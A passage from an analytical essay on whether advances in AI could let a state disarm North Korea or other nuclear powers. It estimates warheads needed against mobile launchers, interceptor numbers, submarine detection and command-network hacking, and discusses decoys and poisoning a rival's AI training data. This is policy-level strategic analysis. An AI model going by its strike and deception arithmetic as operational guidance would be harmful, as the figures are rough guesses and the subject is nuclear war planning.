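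There are too many images for people to check, so software has to pick out the launchers. In a US Air Force test reported in 2021, a recognition program had been trained on images of a single missile taken at a slant. When tested on images of several missiles taken from nearly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. Image recognition has improved since then, but overconfidence would be just as dangerous in a better program.

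Even a very accurate program produces false targets, because other vehicles vastly outnumber launchers. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that mistaking 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. North Korea's sparse traffic would reduce the number of false targets. If 50,000 trucks and buses were in view, the same error rate would produce five per sweep. Sweeps every ten minutes would still produce 720 a day, unless the system could follow each vehicle from one image to the next.

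Kim can also make the search harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would fit inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. North Korea could do something similar, or put out decoy launchers and decoy radio transmitters. Researchers have found that small changes to an object can make recognition software misclassify it, and that these changes often fool even programs their designer has never seen. Fetter and Sankaran think Russia or China might help North Korea with such deception. They also doubt that an adversary would reveal all its tricks in peacetime exercises, so the attacker might first encounter some of them during the attack.

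FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the means of finding them as two systems that evolve together. North Korea's move toward solid fuel fits that description. Older missiles such as the Hwasong-15 use liquid fuel, which crews usually have to load before launch from tanker trucks that give the convoy away. The Hwasong-18, which North Korea first flew in 2023, uses solid fuel and needs no fueling before launch, so it can leave a tunnel and fire with far fewer visible preparations.

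CSIS has mapped several of the missile bases from satellite images. Most are in narrow dead-end valleys, with launchers and missiles in tunnels. CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* describes one with ten underground facilities and nine to twelve launchers, for missiles that can reach all of South Korea and the southern half of Japan. According to Live Science's *Satellite Images Reveal North Korea's Missile Program Is Very Much Alive*, the launcher trucks would scatter from the bases when war came, fire from flat roadside clearings, and move to other clearings to fire again. An attacker who knows about a dead-end valley can watch or block its only exit, but has to find the trucks again once they have left.

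Driverless launchers, which a ruler with automated force would presumably have, could stay on the road for weeks because they have no crews who need food or rest. But they might need more radio contact with headquarters than crewed launchers do, and satellites can locate a transmitter by comparing the signals they receive.

### One launcher, then sixty

A rough calculation shows what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a satellite sees a launcher, which then drives off at 30 kilometres an hour. The average age of the latest image is half the time between satellite passes. Deciding to strike adds five minutes, and a submarine-launched missile takes another 20 to arrive, the shortest time in Fetter and Sankaran's range of 20 to 40 minutes. Suppose also that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys an unprotected truck within 3 kilometres, an area of about 28 square kilometres.

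| Gap between passes | Delay until impact | Launcher could be within | Area to destroy | Warheads if it can go anywhere | Warheads if it must stay on one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 85 minutes | 42.5 km | 5,700 km² | about 200 | about 15 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 km | 710 km² | about 25 | 5 |
| None | 25 minutes | 12.5 km | 490 km² | about 18 | 5 |

These numbers are close to those of Fetter and Sankaran, who estimate that it would take several warheads, up to a dozen, to destroy a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen to destroy one that can use many roads or leave them. Real terrain would help the attacker, because a heavy missile truck can't drive up a mountainside.

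Adding satellites helps the attacker a lot at first, but it barely helps once the gaps in coverage are shorter than about ten minutes, because the launcher keeps moving while the missile is in the air. With 30 launchers loose and 25 warheads for each, the attacker would need 750 warheads. That is nearly half of what the United States could deploy under its last arms treaty with Russia. The explosions would cover almost a fifth of North Korea, so casualties would not be low.

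The alternative is to keep tracking the launcher and correct the missile's course in flight. This would also make conventional weapons useful, since they have to land within metres of a truck. American nuclear missiles can't receive such corrections, partly because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Aircraft and drones overhead could strike faster if they survived North Korea's air defences.

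The next table assumes that Kim has 60 launchers with one warhead each. In the first two rows, half have scattered and half are still at bases the attacker knows about. In the last two, the attack is a complete surprise and all 60 are at their bases. Two weapons aimed at each launcher in a known base destroy it 99% of the time. With good tracking, the attacker finds 80% of the scattered launchers and destroys 90% of those. With near-perfect tracking, both figures are 95%.

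Launch failures and missile defence stop half of the surviving warheads, except in the second row, where they stop 80%. The last column uses the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is each warhead's average chance of getting through.

| Situation | Launchers that survive | q | Chance that at least one warhead lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half scattered, good tracking | 8.7 | 7.3% | 99% |
| Half scattered, near-perfect tracking, strong defence | 3.2 | 1.1% | 48% |
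| Surprise, every base known | 0.6 | 0.5% | 26% |
| Surprise, one base with nine launchers missed | 9.5 | 7.9% | over 99% |

The attacker's best chance is a surprise attack in peacetime. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes the same point about Russia and China, whose mobile launchers normally sit in garrison, where they are fixed targets. But even a surprise attack that goes as planned leaves about a one-in-four chance of losing a city. Overlooking a single valley makes a hit nearly certain, and the attacker can't know whether he has overlooked one. In 2022 Ankit Panda wrote in 19FortyFive that striking all of North Korea's nuclear forces was "already implausible" for the United States and South Korea.

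The assumptions behind the table are guesses. They also leave out shared failures, such as malicious code in every launcher or a breakdown of the attacker's tracking network.

### Shooting down what is left

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the current defence against missiles aimed at the American mainland. It fires interceptors meant to collide with a warhead while it coasts through space. The United States has 44 interceptors, according to the Heritage Foundation. As of 2021, 40 were in Alaska and four in California, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The United States built the system with North Korea and Iran in mind because it couldn't stop a large or advanced Russian or Chinese attack.

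Pimpale puts each interceptor's chance of a hit at 55%. If the defenders fire four at each missile and the failures are independent, they have about a 96% chance of stopping it. Defending against ten missiles, roughly the most that American intelligence thought Kim had in 2025, would take 40 interceptors and leave about a 34% chance that at least one warhead gets through.

Decoys would make the defense much less effective. If ten missiles each release one warhead and three balloons that look like warheads, the defenders face 40 objects and can fire only about one interceptor at each. Four or five of the ten warheads would probably get through.

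A 2022 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical North Korean attack concluded that the United States couldn't rely on its missile defences against even a limited strike and probably wouldn't be able to within 15 years (Thomas 2022, *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable*). Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the country had spent some $350 billion on missile defence over 70 years. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the study's conclusion, citing recent successful tests and a positive report from the Pentagon's own tester. Successful tests show that the hardware can work, but it is harder to establish whether the system could tell real warheads from unfamiliar decoys.

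The United States plans to buy more interceptors, but Kim is also building more missiles. The Biden administration intended to add 20 interceptors from 2028, according to the Atlantic Council. If Kim has 50 long-range missiles by 2035, as the Pentagon's intelligence agency thinks possible, the resulting 64 interceptors would let about 19 through if they were no better than today's, even if the missiles carried no decoys. The new interceptors should be better, but they would have to be much better to prevent this.

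Militarnyi's *North Korea's Nuclear Arsenal Is Gradually Outpacing US Missile Defense Capabilities* reports a Bloomberg analysis with a similar conclusion. It also quotes South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, as saying in January that the North could make material for up to 20 warheads a year, twice David Albright's estimate of North Korea's output.

Kim could also avoid these interceptors with a hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead that a rocket launches into space and that then re-enters the atmosphere early and glides to its target. It flies at an altitude of 40 to 50 kilometres, and interceptors of this type don't work below about 100. North Korea says it has tested such weapons, though over much shorter distances than it would need to reach America.

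### Interceptors in orbit

A missile is easiest to see while its engines are burning, and it hasn't yet released any decoys. Fetter and Sankaran put this boost phase at three to five minutes, so an interceptor must already be nearby. North Korea is small enough that interceptors on ships or aircraft offshore might be close enough, which would be impossible against missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

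Even that is much harder against solid-fuel missiles, because they burn out sooner. The American Physical Society's *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) models interceptors fired from an altitude of 15 kilometres, with top speeds of 4 and 5 kilometres a second, against the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. *Drone-based, Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean ICBMs* concludes that interceptors on drones off the coast would struggle to defend the whole mainland against the liquid-fuel missiles and couldn't defend it against the Hwasong-18.

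Satellites carrying interceptors could pass over North Korea, but they wouldn't stay there. Suppose a missile burns for three minutes and the defenders take one minute to detect it and decide. The interceptor takes 20 seconds to get up to speed, then covers 4 kilometres a second for the remaining 100 seconds. It can therefore reach 400 kilometres in any direction, a circle of about 500,000 square kilometres. A sphere around the Earth at an altitude of 300 kilometres has an area of about 560 million square kilometres, so keeping one interceptor within reach at all times takes roughly 1,100 in orbit.

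If the decision takes half a minute longer, the number of interceptors needed in orbit rises to about 2,300. Orbits that cross Korea more often would reduce that number, and overlap between the interceptors' coverage circles would increase it. Stopping ten missiles launched together would require ten interceptors within reach, and so about ten times as many in orbit.

People usually credit the estimate of about 1,600 interceptors for a single Hwasong-18 to the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (Lamb, Grego and colleagues, 2025). The rough calculation above puts this figure in the right range. In 2003, American officials said that 300 to 600 interceptors costing $50 billion would be enough, but the society found that even a bare-minimum system would need more than a thousand, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003).

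President Trump took up the idea again in January 2025, when he ordered the missile defence programme now called Golden Dome. That May he put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be working by the end of his term. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the same month that orbiting interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

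A more recent study, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair 2026), finds that a constellation of orbiting interceptors would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of satellites, depending on the threat and the interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Because the satellites fall out of orbit and need replacing, Stein and colleagues describe launching the constellation as only a down payment. They call the defence brittle and think Russia and China could easily get around it. North Korea has fewer means of doing so, but it could exhaust the few interceptors overhead by launching several missiles at once from one place.

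Pimpale is more optimistic about the technology, arguing that AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford around 100,000 interceptors in orbit. That depends on how much AI helps weapons research in general. At 2026 costs, Golden Dome might stop one or two missiles from a ruler like Kim, but a president still couldn't attack him and expect no retaliation.

### Who would pay for a mistake

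None of these interceptors would protect Seoul. A short-range missile launched from North Korea arrives within minutes and, depending on its path, may never rise high enough for them to hit. South Korea and Japan rely on other systems, including THAAD. The United States has eight THAAD batteries worldwide, and the one in South Korea is too far south to cover Seoul. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot interceptors failed against Iraqi missiles that were breaking up in flight, because the debris acted as unintended decoys and confused their tracking. Engineers needed eleven software changes to fix the problem.

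The warheads that get through would therefore probably land on American allies. Greater Seoul has about half of South Korea's 52 million people, and greater Tokyo has more than 35 million. The Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people in a city of about 350,000, and Kim's simpler warheads are probably about as powerful. In the first row of the table of attacks on 60 launchers, about four warheads would land.

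This means the inequality p × L > G differs between governments, because the United States would get much of the gain (G) from disarming Kim, while South Korea and Japan would suffer most of the loss (L). An American planner might count a strike that left two or three short-range missiles as a success, but no South Korean president could. The United States would find it hard to attack without the two countries' support, because it would want to use its bases there. It also has tens of thousands of troops in both countries, within range of the same missiles.

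Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers in past crises, but none of these ended in an attack, even though it was already doubtful that the small arsenals would survive one. He mainly credits conventional deterrence, along with alliances, norms and geography, and expects these to matter more as arsenals become easier to destroy.

### South Korea's Kill Chain

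South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has its own plan, called Kill Chain, for a first strike on the North's. The other two parts of its strategy are missile defence and a plan to retaliate against the North's leaders. The forces for Kill Chain include F-35 stealth fighters and a large stock of home-built ballistic missiles, some with warheads heavy enough to attack bunkers.

In the 2010s, South Korean officials allowed about 30 minutes for the plan: one minute to detect a threat, one to identify it, three to decide and 25 to strike. That schedule made some sense against missiles that had to be fuelled in the open. A launcher carrying a solid-fuel missile can leave its tunnel, fire and drive away in less time.

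South Korea finished launching five military reconnaissance satellites in 2025, four of them with radar. Together they pass over a given place roughly every two hours, so on their own they would usually miss a launcher that came out of hiding for 20 minutes. South Korea plans to add several dozen small satellites to shorten the gap between passes to about half an hour. It also has aircraft, drones and American intelligence.

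Kill Chain could still do a lot of damage to fixed targets. South Korean missiles could close tunnel mouths, wreck known bases and hit command posts within minutes, with no fallout. If that cut the number of warheads reaching Seoul from ten to four, it would save many lives in a war that had already begun. Using Kill Chain to disarm Kim in peacetime would have the same problem as an American attack, because the launchers it missed would fire.

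The plan also pushes Kim to respond. Bowers (2022), in *Counterforce Dilemmas and the Risk of Nuclear War in East Asia*, describes what looks like an escalating arms competition between North Korea's nuclear forces and South Korea's conventional ones. Kim's easiest answer to a better Kill Chain is to build more launchers and send them out of their tunnels earlier in a crisis.

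## The argument that a large lead in AI would defeat nuclear deterrence

Disarming North Korea would be very hard with the satellites, interceptors and software of 2026, or with modest improvements on them. Some writers on AI expect much larger improvements. They argue that the country with the best AI would quickly develop sensors, weapons and defences that nobody else had, and could then disarm a nuclear rival before the rival could adapt. If they are right, nuclear weapons would protect a one-person regime only until some other country got far enough ahead in AI.

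### The claim in its strong form

The boldest version of this argument is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A country with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers. Aschenbrenner expects them to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very fast.

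In his view this advantage would extend to nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice would cross the border undetected and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He also allows for inventions nobody can foresee, such as a way to switch off nuclear weapons remotely.

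Aschenbrenner discusses these possibilities in one paragraph, without calculations. The Gulf War is also an awkward comparison, because the coalition couldn't reliably find Iraq's mobile missile launchers despite its superior technology.

Pimpale (2026) gives a more detailed version in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. His argument depends on cost and doesn't require superintelligence. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to about a tenth, even without progress in robotics. Cold War planners used the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile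 still costs $1 million, missile defence becomes the better investment.

Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research takes 28% to 48% of their spending and administration and sales take another 21% to 22%, and AI could do much of that work. The remaining 31% to 51% is spent on making and launching rockets, which involves physical labour, office work and purchased parts.

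On these figures, even if AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would still be a third to a half of what they are now. To get down to a tenth, production would also have to become two-thirds to four-fifths cheaper, without better robots. Pimpale expects purchased parts to get cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Military contractors also pay extra for paperwork and security clearances. A twofold or threefold saving is easier to defend on this evidence than a tenfold one.

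### Finding submarines

Submarines protect the largest arsenals, so AI can't defeat nuclear deterrence in general unless it helps an attacker find those submarines. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter, and shipping is making the sea noisier. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide because they are so hard to detect, even by another submarine.

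Pimpale would search for submarines from space. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. Lasers on other satellites might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, if the sky is clear. Both methods give a submarine's position only for a moment, so he would then use underwater drones to follow it.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones could track submarines. The drones would have to be quiet, they carry little power, and they can barely communicate under water. Even watching just the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

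A drone that could hear a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away would cover about 80 square kilometres. By a rough calculation, watching 10 million square kilometres, an area the size of Europe, would take about 130,000 such drones, and watching the whole ocean would take about 4.6 million. Waiting outside a port and trailing each submarine as it leaves would take far fewer, provided the submarine's escorts didn't destroy them.

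From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. According to Winter-Levy, however, it was never good enough at this to attempt a disarming strike.

Recent technical studies mostly support the sceptics. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He found that only the use of AI to process sounds picked up by listening equipment offers a real improvement, and that the improvement is gradual. He concludes that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive today. This conflicts with Pimpale's hopes for satellites, though Pimpale is writing about the mid-2030s and assumes much cheaper hardware.

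Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the same sensors and drones can also protect submarines by detecting the vessels that hunt them. That would help Russia and China most, because their submarines stay closer to home. Winter-Levy cites Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

A 20-year forecast assumes that science advances at roughly its usual speed. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made about a century of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, undersea sensing would be fifty years ahead of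 the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

One example in the OpenAI paper is superconducting sensors, which are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull. They would be more practical if they worked at higher temperatures, and researchers are using AI to look for suitable materials but have no confirmed breakthrough. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues say there is no sound way yet to predict how much AI will speed up science. Even a century of research also can't make a signal detectable if the ocean has drowned it out.

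Even if the sceptics are right, their conclusion helps only some rulers. Sanchez writes about submarines that are hard to find now. A small country's first missile submarine would probably be noisy, and would leave from a known port. Horowitz suggests that uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons could help states with few submarines, because the vehicles could stay at sea for months, but he thinks most governments would fear losing control of them. A ruler who already relied on automated force might fear that less.

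### Attacking the command network

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and control, and the hardest to assess.

By late 2026 AI systems could find unknown flaws in software. Pimpale gives Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, and Pruet and colleagues name cyber security as an area of rapid improvement. This isn't evidence that AI could disarm an arsenal, and Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright.

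An attacker would probably have to break in well in advance and stay hidden until the day of the attack. The longer the intrusion lasted, the more likely the other side would be to discover it and take it for the start of a war. Nuclear states use several networks with different frequencies and software, and some of their equipment isn't digital at all. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are old, simple technology with no network connection, so an attacker would have to hack the systems that carry the orders.

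The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems. Such a weapon would still have to affect buried cables, radios and equipment with no outside connection.

Partial success is more likely. Winter-Levy thinks hacking might delay retaliation, giving the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and launchers. Killing the leaders could have the same effect. But if the ruler's machines are set to launch when they lose contact with him, cutting the link would start the war the attacker was trying to prevent.

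The attacker also has to prevent launch on warning, in which a state fires its missiles when its radars or satellites detect an attack, before any warhead lands. Submarines close to the coast can shorten the warning by firing missiles on a low, flat path. Pimpale estimates that such missiles cover 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, compared with about half an hour for a missile fired from another continent. The attacker could also tamper with the warning data to make officers doubt what they see. North Korea has few means of detecting an attack early, so its launch on warning would be easier to prevent. AI could help states with better sensors to resist because, as Horowitz notes, recognising a launch faster would give leaders more time to think.

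### Hiding behind AI

In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogelman, predicted that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That quarter has ended, and mobile launchers are still hard to follow. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more computing power won't solve the problem. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains why.

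Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. A computer needs a theory about which data to distrust, and it can't get that theory from the same data. Geist's other argument comes from the mathematics of computing. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. If each of 30 vehicles might be a launcher or a decoy, there are about a billion possible combinations, and with 60 vehicles there are about a billion billion. More sensors would rule out some combinations, but the extra data can increase the computing needed faster than anyone can supply it.

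Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and a program can often find a nearly correct answer quickly without checking every combination. That may be enough in a tank battle, but a nearly correct list of launchers isn't enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy says he might not go as far as Geist on the limits of computing. False data is a harder problem to overcome, because the enemy can make it worse on purpose.

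Geist thinks AI would help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Karadeniz's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which combine deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue that a rival close to superintelligence could get the chance to disarm others.

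The defender also has an advantage in testing, because it knows its own launchers and can try out disguises against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what the disguises will be. A ruler with automated force could send out empty convoys and generate false radio traffic every day without needing thousands of people to keep the secret. But he would need fairly good AI to do this, and if the attacker's AI were far better, it might detect that the false convoys all behaved alike.

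### Everything at once

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do together: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the missiles in silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks cost has been the main obstacle, and that cheap research could let one country work on all six at once.

Different methods of countering a nuclear arsenal can make up for each other's failures. A launcher that survives the attack matters less if missile defence is good, and a submarine that survives matters less if its crew receives no orders for several hours. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, describes it as doubtful that either destroying the weapons or intercepting them would be enough alone, but plausible that the two together would be. Critics who examine each method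 separately can overlook this combined effect.

Submarines still leave an attacker very little room for error. Suppose a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all ten about 60% of the time. At 99% each, it succeeds about 90% of the time, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives with its warheads. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because the attacker would probably rely on one new kind of sensor. That sensor might find every submarine, or none if the defending country had discovered how to fool it.

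Nobody could test the whole attack beforehand. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the American president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and if he did, he would still have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that claim. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union did and never used it to disarm its rival. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public wouldn't tolerate such an attack and to their wish not to look like aggressors.

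The ruler of a one-person regime wouldn't need public approval to risk relying on an untested system. Horowitz describes a period early in the life of many technologies when people trust them too much. A ruler surrounded by machines and flatterers could stay overconfident in such a system for a long time.

### Arsenals as bought time

If AI keeps improving quickly, an arsenal that deters today might not deter in ten years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time, which is useful only if the state can improve its defences with its own AI. Such a state can use a few safe years to build better submarines or new ways of delivering warheads, which keep it safe for a few more. A state without AI falls further behind until someone can disarm it or its economy becomes too small to matter.

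The post compares this with the early Cold War, when new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to respond. If the United States had had a large force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it might have been tempted to strike first.

By this reasoning, China is probably safe from an American lead because it has its own AI industry and could respond to each new threat. Russia has far more warheads than China but can barely compete in AI, so the post predicts that it will become obsolete unless another country supplies it with chips and models. The Soviet Union collapsed without being defeated in battle. Small nuclear powers are in the weakest position.

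A leading country might not need to attack. It could build up conventional forces, deniably sabotage its rival's industry, and spread propaganda among the rival's elite, keeping each step too small to justify a nuclear war. A serious difficulty, acknowledged in the post, is that nobody can predict which step a leader will decide is too much. North Korea's record suggests that a ruler can also withstand a great deal of this pressure.

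Whether the time is useful depends on how quickly a lead in AI turns into military advantage and how quickly the threatened state adapts, as Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours. A global missile defence would take years to build, and rivals could watch the satellites going up. The Trump administration's own estimate for its missile defence programme is three years, which would give a rival time to respond. Better software for analysing images from existing satellites could arrive within months without outsiders seeing it. Such improvements may be the greatest danger to a threatened state. However, armies take much longer to test and adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it.

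The post may also underrate how much a backward state can do in the time it has. It can dig tunnels, hang nets over roads and build decoys without advanced AI. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $100,000, so the defence spends a tenth as much as the attacker. But if each missile also releases ten $10,000 decoys that the defence can't tell from the warhead, the missile costs $1.1 million, and so do the eleven interceptors needed to stop everything. With more than ten decoys, defence costs more than attack, which favours the poorer country. If AI can pick out the decoys, they are a waste of money, so the outcome depends more on how well the decoys deceive the defence than on who has the bigger budget.

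A ruler could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Winter-Levy mentions Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of miles, and the possibility of smuggling a nuclear device into the enemy's country in advance. Both would get around even a perfect missile shield, though neither would help a ruler who had lost control of his weapons.

### The small ruler, his patron and the ruler of an AI power

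A ruler who seized the leading AI power would hold this lead himself. His own arsenal would be safe as long as he stayed ahead, and he could use the lead to threaten other states' arsenals. According to the post, he probably could not disarm China, but he might disarm or outgrow the smaller nuclear states.

The ruler of a small state could do little with the time his weapons gave him. He would have few scientists, few chips and little electricity to spare, and an automated army would need them too. His best investments would be cheap ones, such as tunnels and decoys. These might preserve enough doubt about whether a strike would destroy his weapons to deter an attacker who had little to gain from removing him.

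A powerful patron could change this. China or Russia could give Kim Jong Un satellite warnings of an attack, provide AI models that design better decoys, or threaten retaliation themselves. China would have its own reason to help, because many of the satellites and drones that could disarm North Korea would also threaten Chinese launchers and submarines. The attacker would have to consider whether China would let it finish building these systems.

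The patron's help would give it power over the ruler. China already has leverage over Pyongyang through the coal and food it supplies, which is why the post predicts that small nuclear powers will end up as vassals. A ruler who also got his soldiers' software from China could lose his army if China stopped maintaining the software or used a hidden way to switch it off. If he threatened China with nuclear weapons over a missed software update, the threat would be hard to believe because he also depends on China for protection.

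### A ruler who needs his people less

Nuclear deterrence depends on leaders fearing the loss of their cities. Most leaders have practical reasons to fear it, whatever they feel about the inhabitants, who pay taxes, build weapons and serve in the army. In a reply to a reader's comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author argued that automation could remove those reasons, because a government whose factories ran without people would have an incentive to stop caring about its civilians. The reader had pointed out that machines are also easier to replace than people, since an owner can spread AI systems over many sites and restore lost ones from copies.

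The author worries more that such a government would bargain recklessly than that it would start a nuclear war on purpose. The reason comes from applying the inequality for attackers, p × L > G, to the ruler. He will accept a chance of nuclear war of up to G divided by L, where G is what he hopes to gain and L is what he would lose in the war. If he wants disputed territory worth a hundredth of what he would lose, he should accept a risk of up to 1%. If automation makes the same destruction matter a tenth as much to him, he should accept up to 10%. His opponents still have people to lose, so they would accept much less.

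This would also strengthen his nuclear deterrent. Foreign governments would more readily believe that he would answer even a limited air raid with nuclear weapons if they thought he didn't much mind the counterstrike. Goldstein and Salib mention an extreme version, in which a weak state threatens to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and ruin the climate for everyone, which no missile defence could stop. That threat is somewhat less absurd when the leader doesn't need his population.

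The argument is speculation, since no ruler has ever been able to rule without depending on his people. Mao Zedong, who at least claimed not to fear the losses, provides a little evidence. In 1957 he told Communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. Other leaders found this talk alarming, but his nuclear policy was cautious. When China got the bomb in 1964, it promised never to use it first and kept its arsenal small.

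A ruler with an automated economy would still have things to lose. He would presumably value his own life, and his power would depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories, which are large, expensive and easy to see from space. From the 1970s, American planners gave more weight to targets they thought Soviet leaders valued, including the leaders' own bunkers and forces. Foreign governments could similarly deter this ruler by threatening him and his machines. This would be harder if he had spread out the machines and moved underground.

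### Pressure to launch early or spread the weapons

A ruler who expects that an enemy will soon be able to disarm him has reason to act while his weapons still work. Pruet and colleagues distinguish between gradual and abrupt progress. If the benefits of AI arrive slowly, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a rival is about to gain a sudden, decisive advantage, a preventive attack becomes more attractive.

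Launching nuclear weapons first is still usually a bad way to survive. Suppose the ruler believes there is a probability d that a disarming strike is under way, and that he would not survive it. If he waits, his chance of survival is 1 − d. If he launches first and has a 5% chance of surviving the response, launching improves his odds only if d is above 95%. A single warning explosion over the sea might leave him a 40% chance, which would improve his odds if d were above 60%. A large foreign lead in AI makes him more likely to reach such high estimates, because he would know that a disarming strike might succeed, would have less time to check a warning, and might suspect that the enemy had tampered with his sensors.

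Long before that point, he can take less drastic precautions. He can send his launchers out of their tunnels, keep them moving, and have their crews use the radio less so that satellites can't locate them. He can also give someone else, or a machine, the authority to fire. Winter-Levy warns that each of these steps makes the weapons safer from attack but an accident more likely. Trucks that drive faster crash more often, and a crew that rarely uses its radio may not learn that an alarm was false. Goldstein and Salib suggest that more states might build systems that launch unless someone sends a coded signal at regular intervals.

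Horowitz expects the states least confident of their ability to retaliate to take the biggest risks with AI in nuclear systems. These would include most states with small arsenals. Pimpale points out that major powers would start to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning as soon as they believed that an enemy's AI project might succeed, even if it never did.

The ruler's remaining option is to slow the project down. He could interfere with the leading country's supply chains, corrupt the data its AI learns from, or sabotage its training runs. Pimpale thinks such measures would work only if they came early, and that physical attacks on data centres would probably start a war. A treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing used for military research could ease the pressure on both sides, but the leading country would give up an advantage for little in return.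 It would have even less reason to sign if the treaty benefited a dictator whose weapons it hoped to neutralise.
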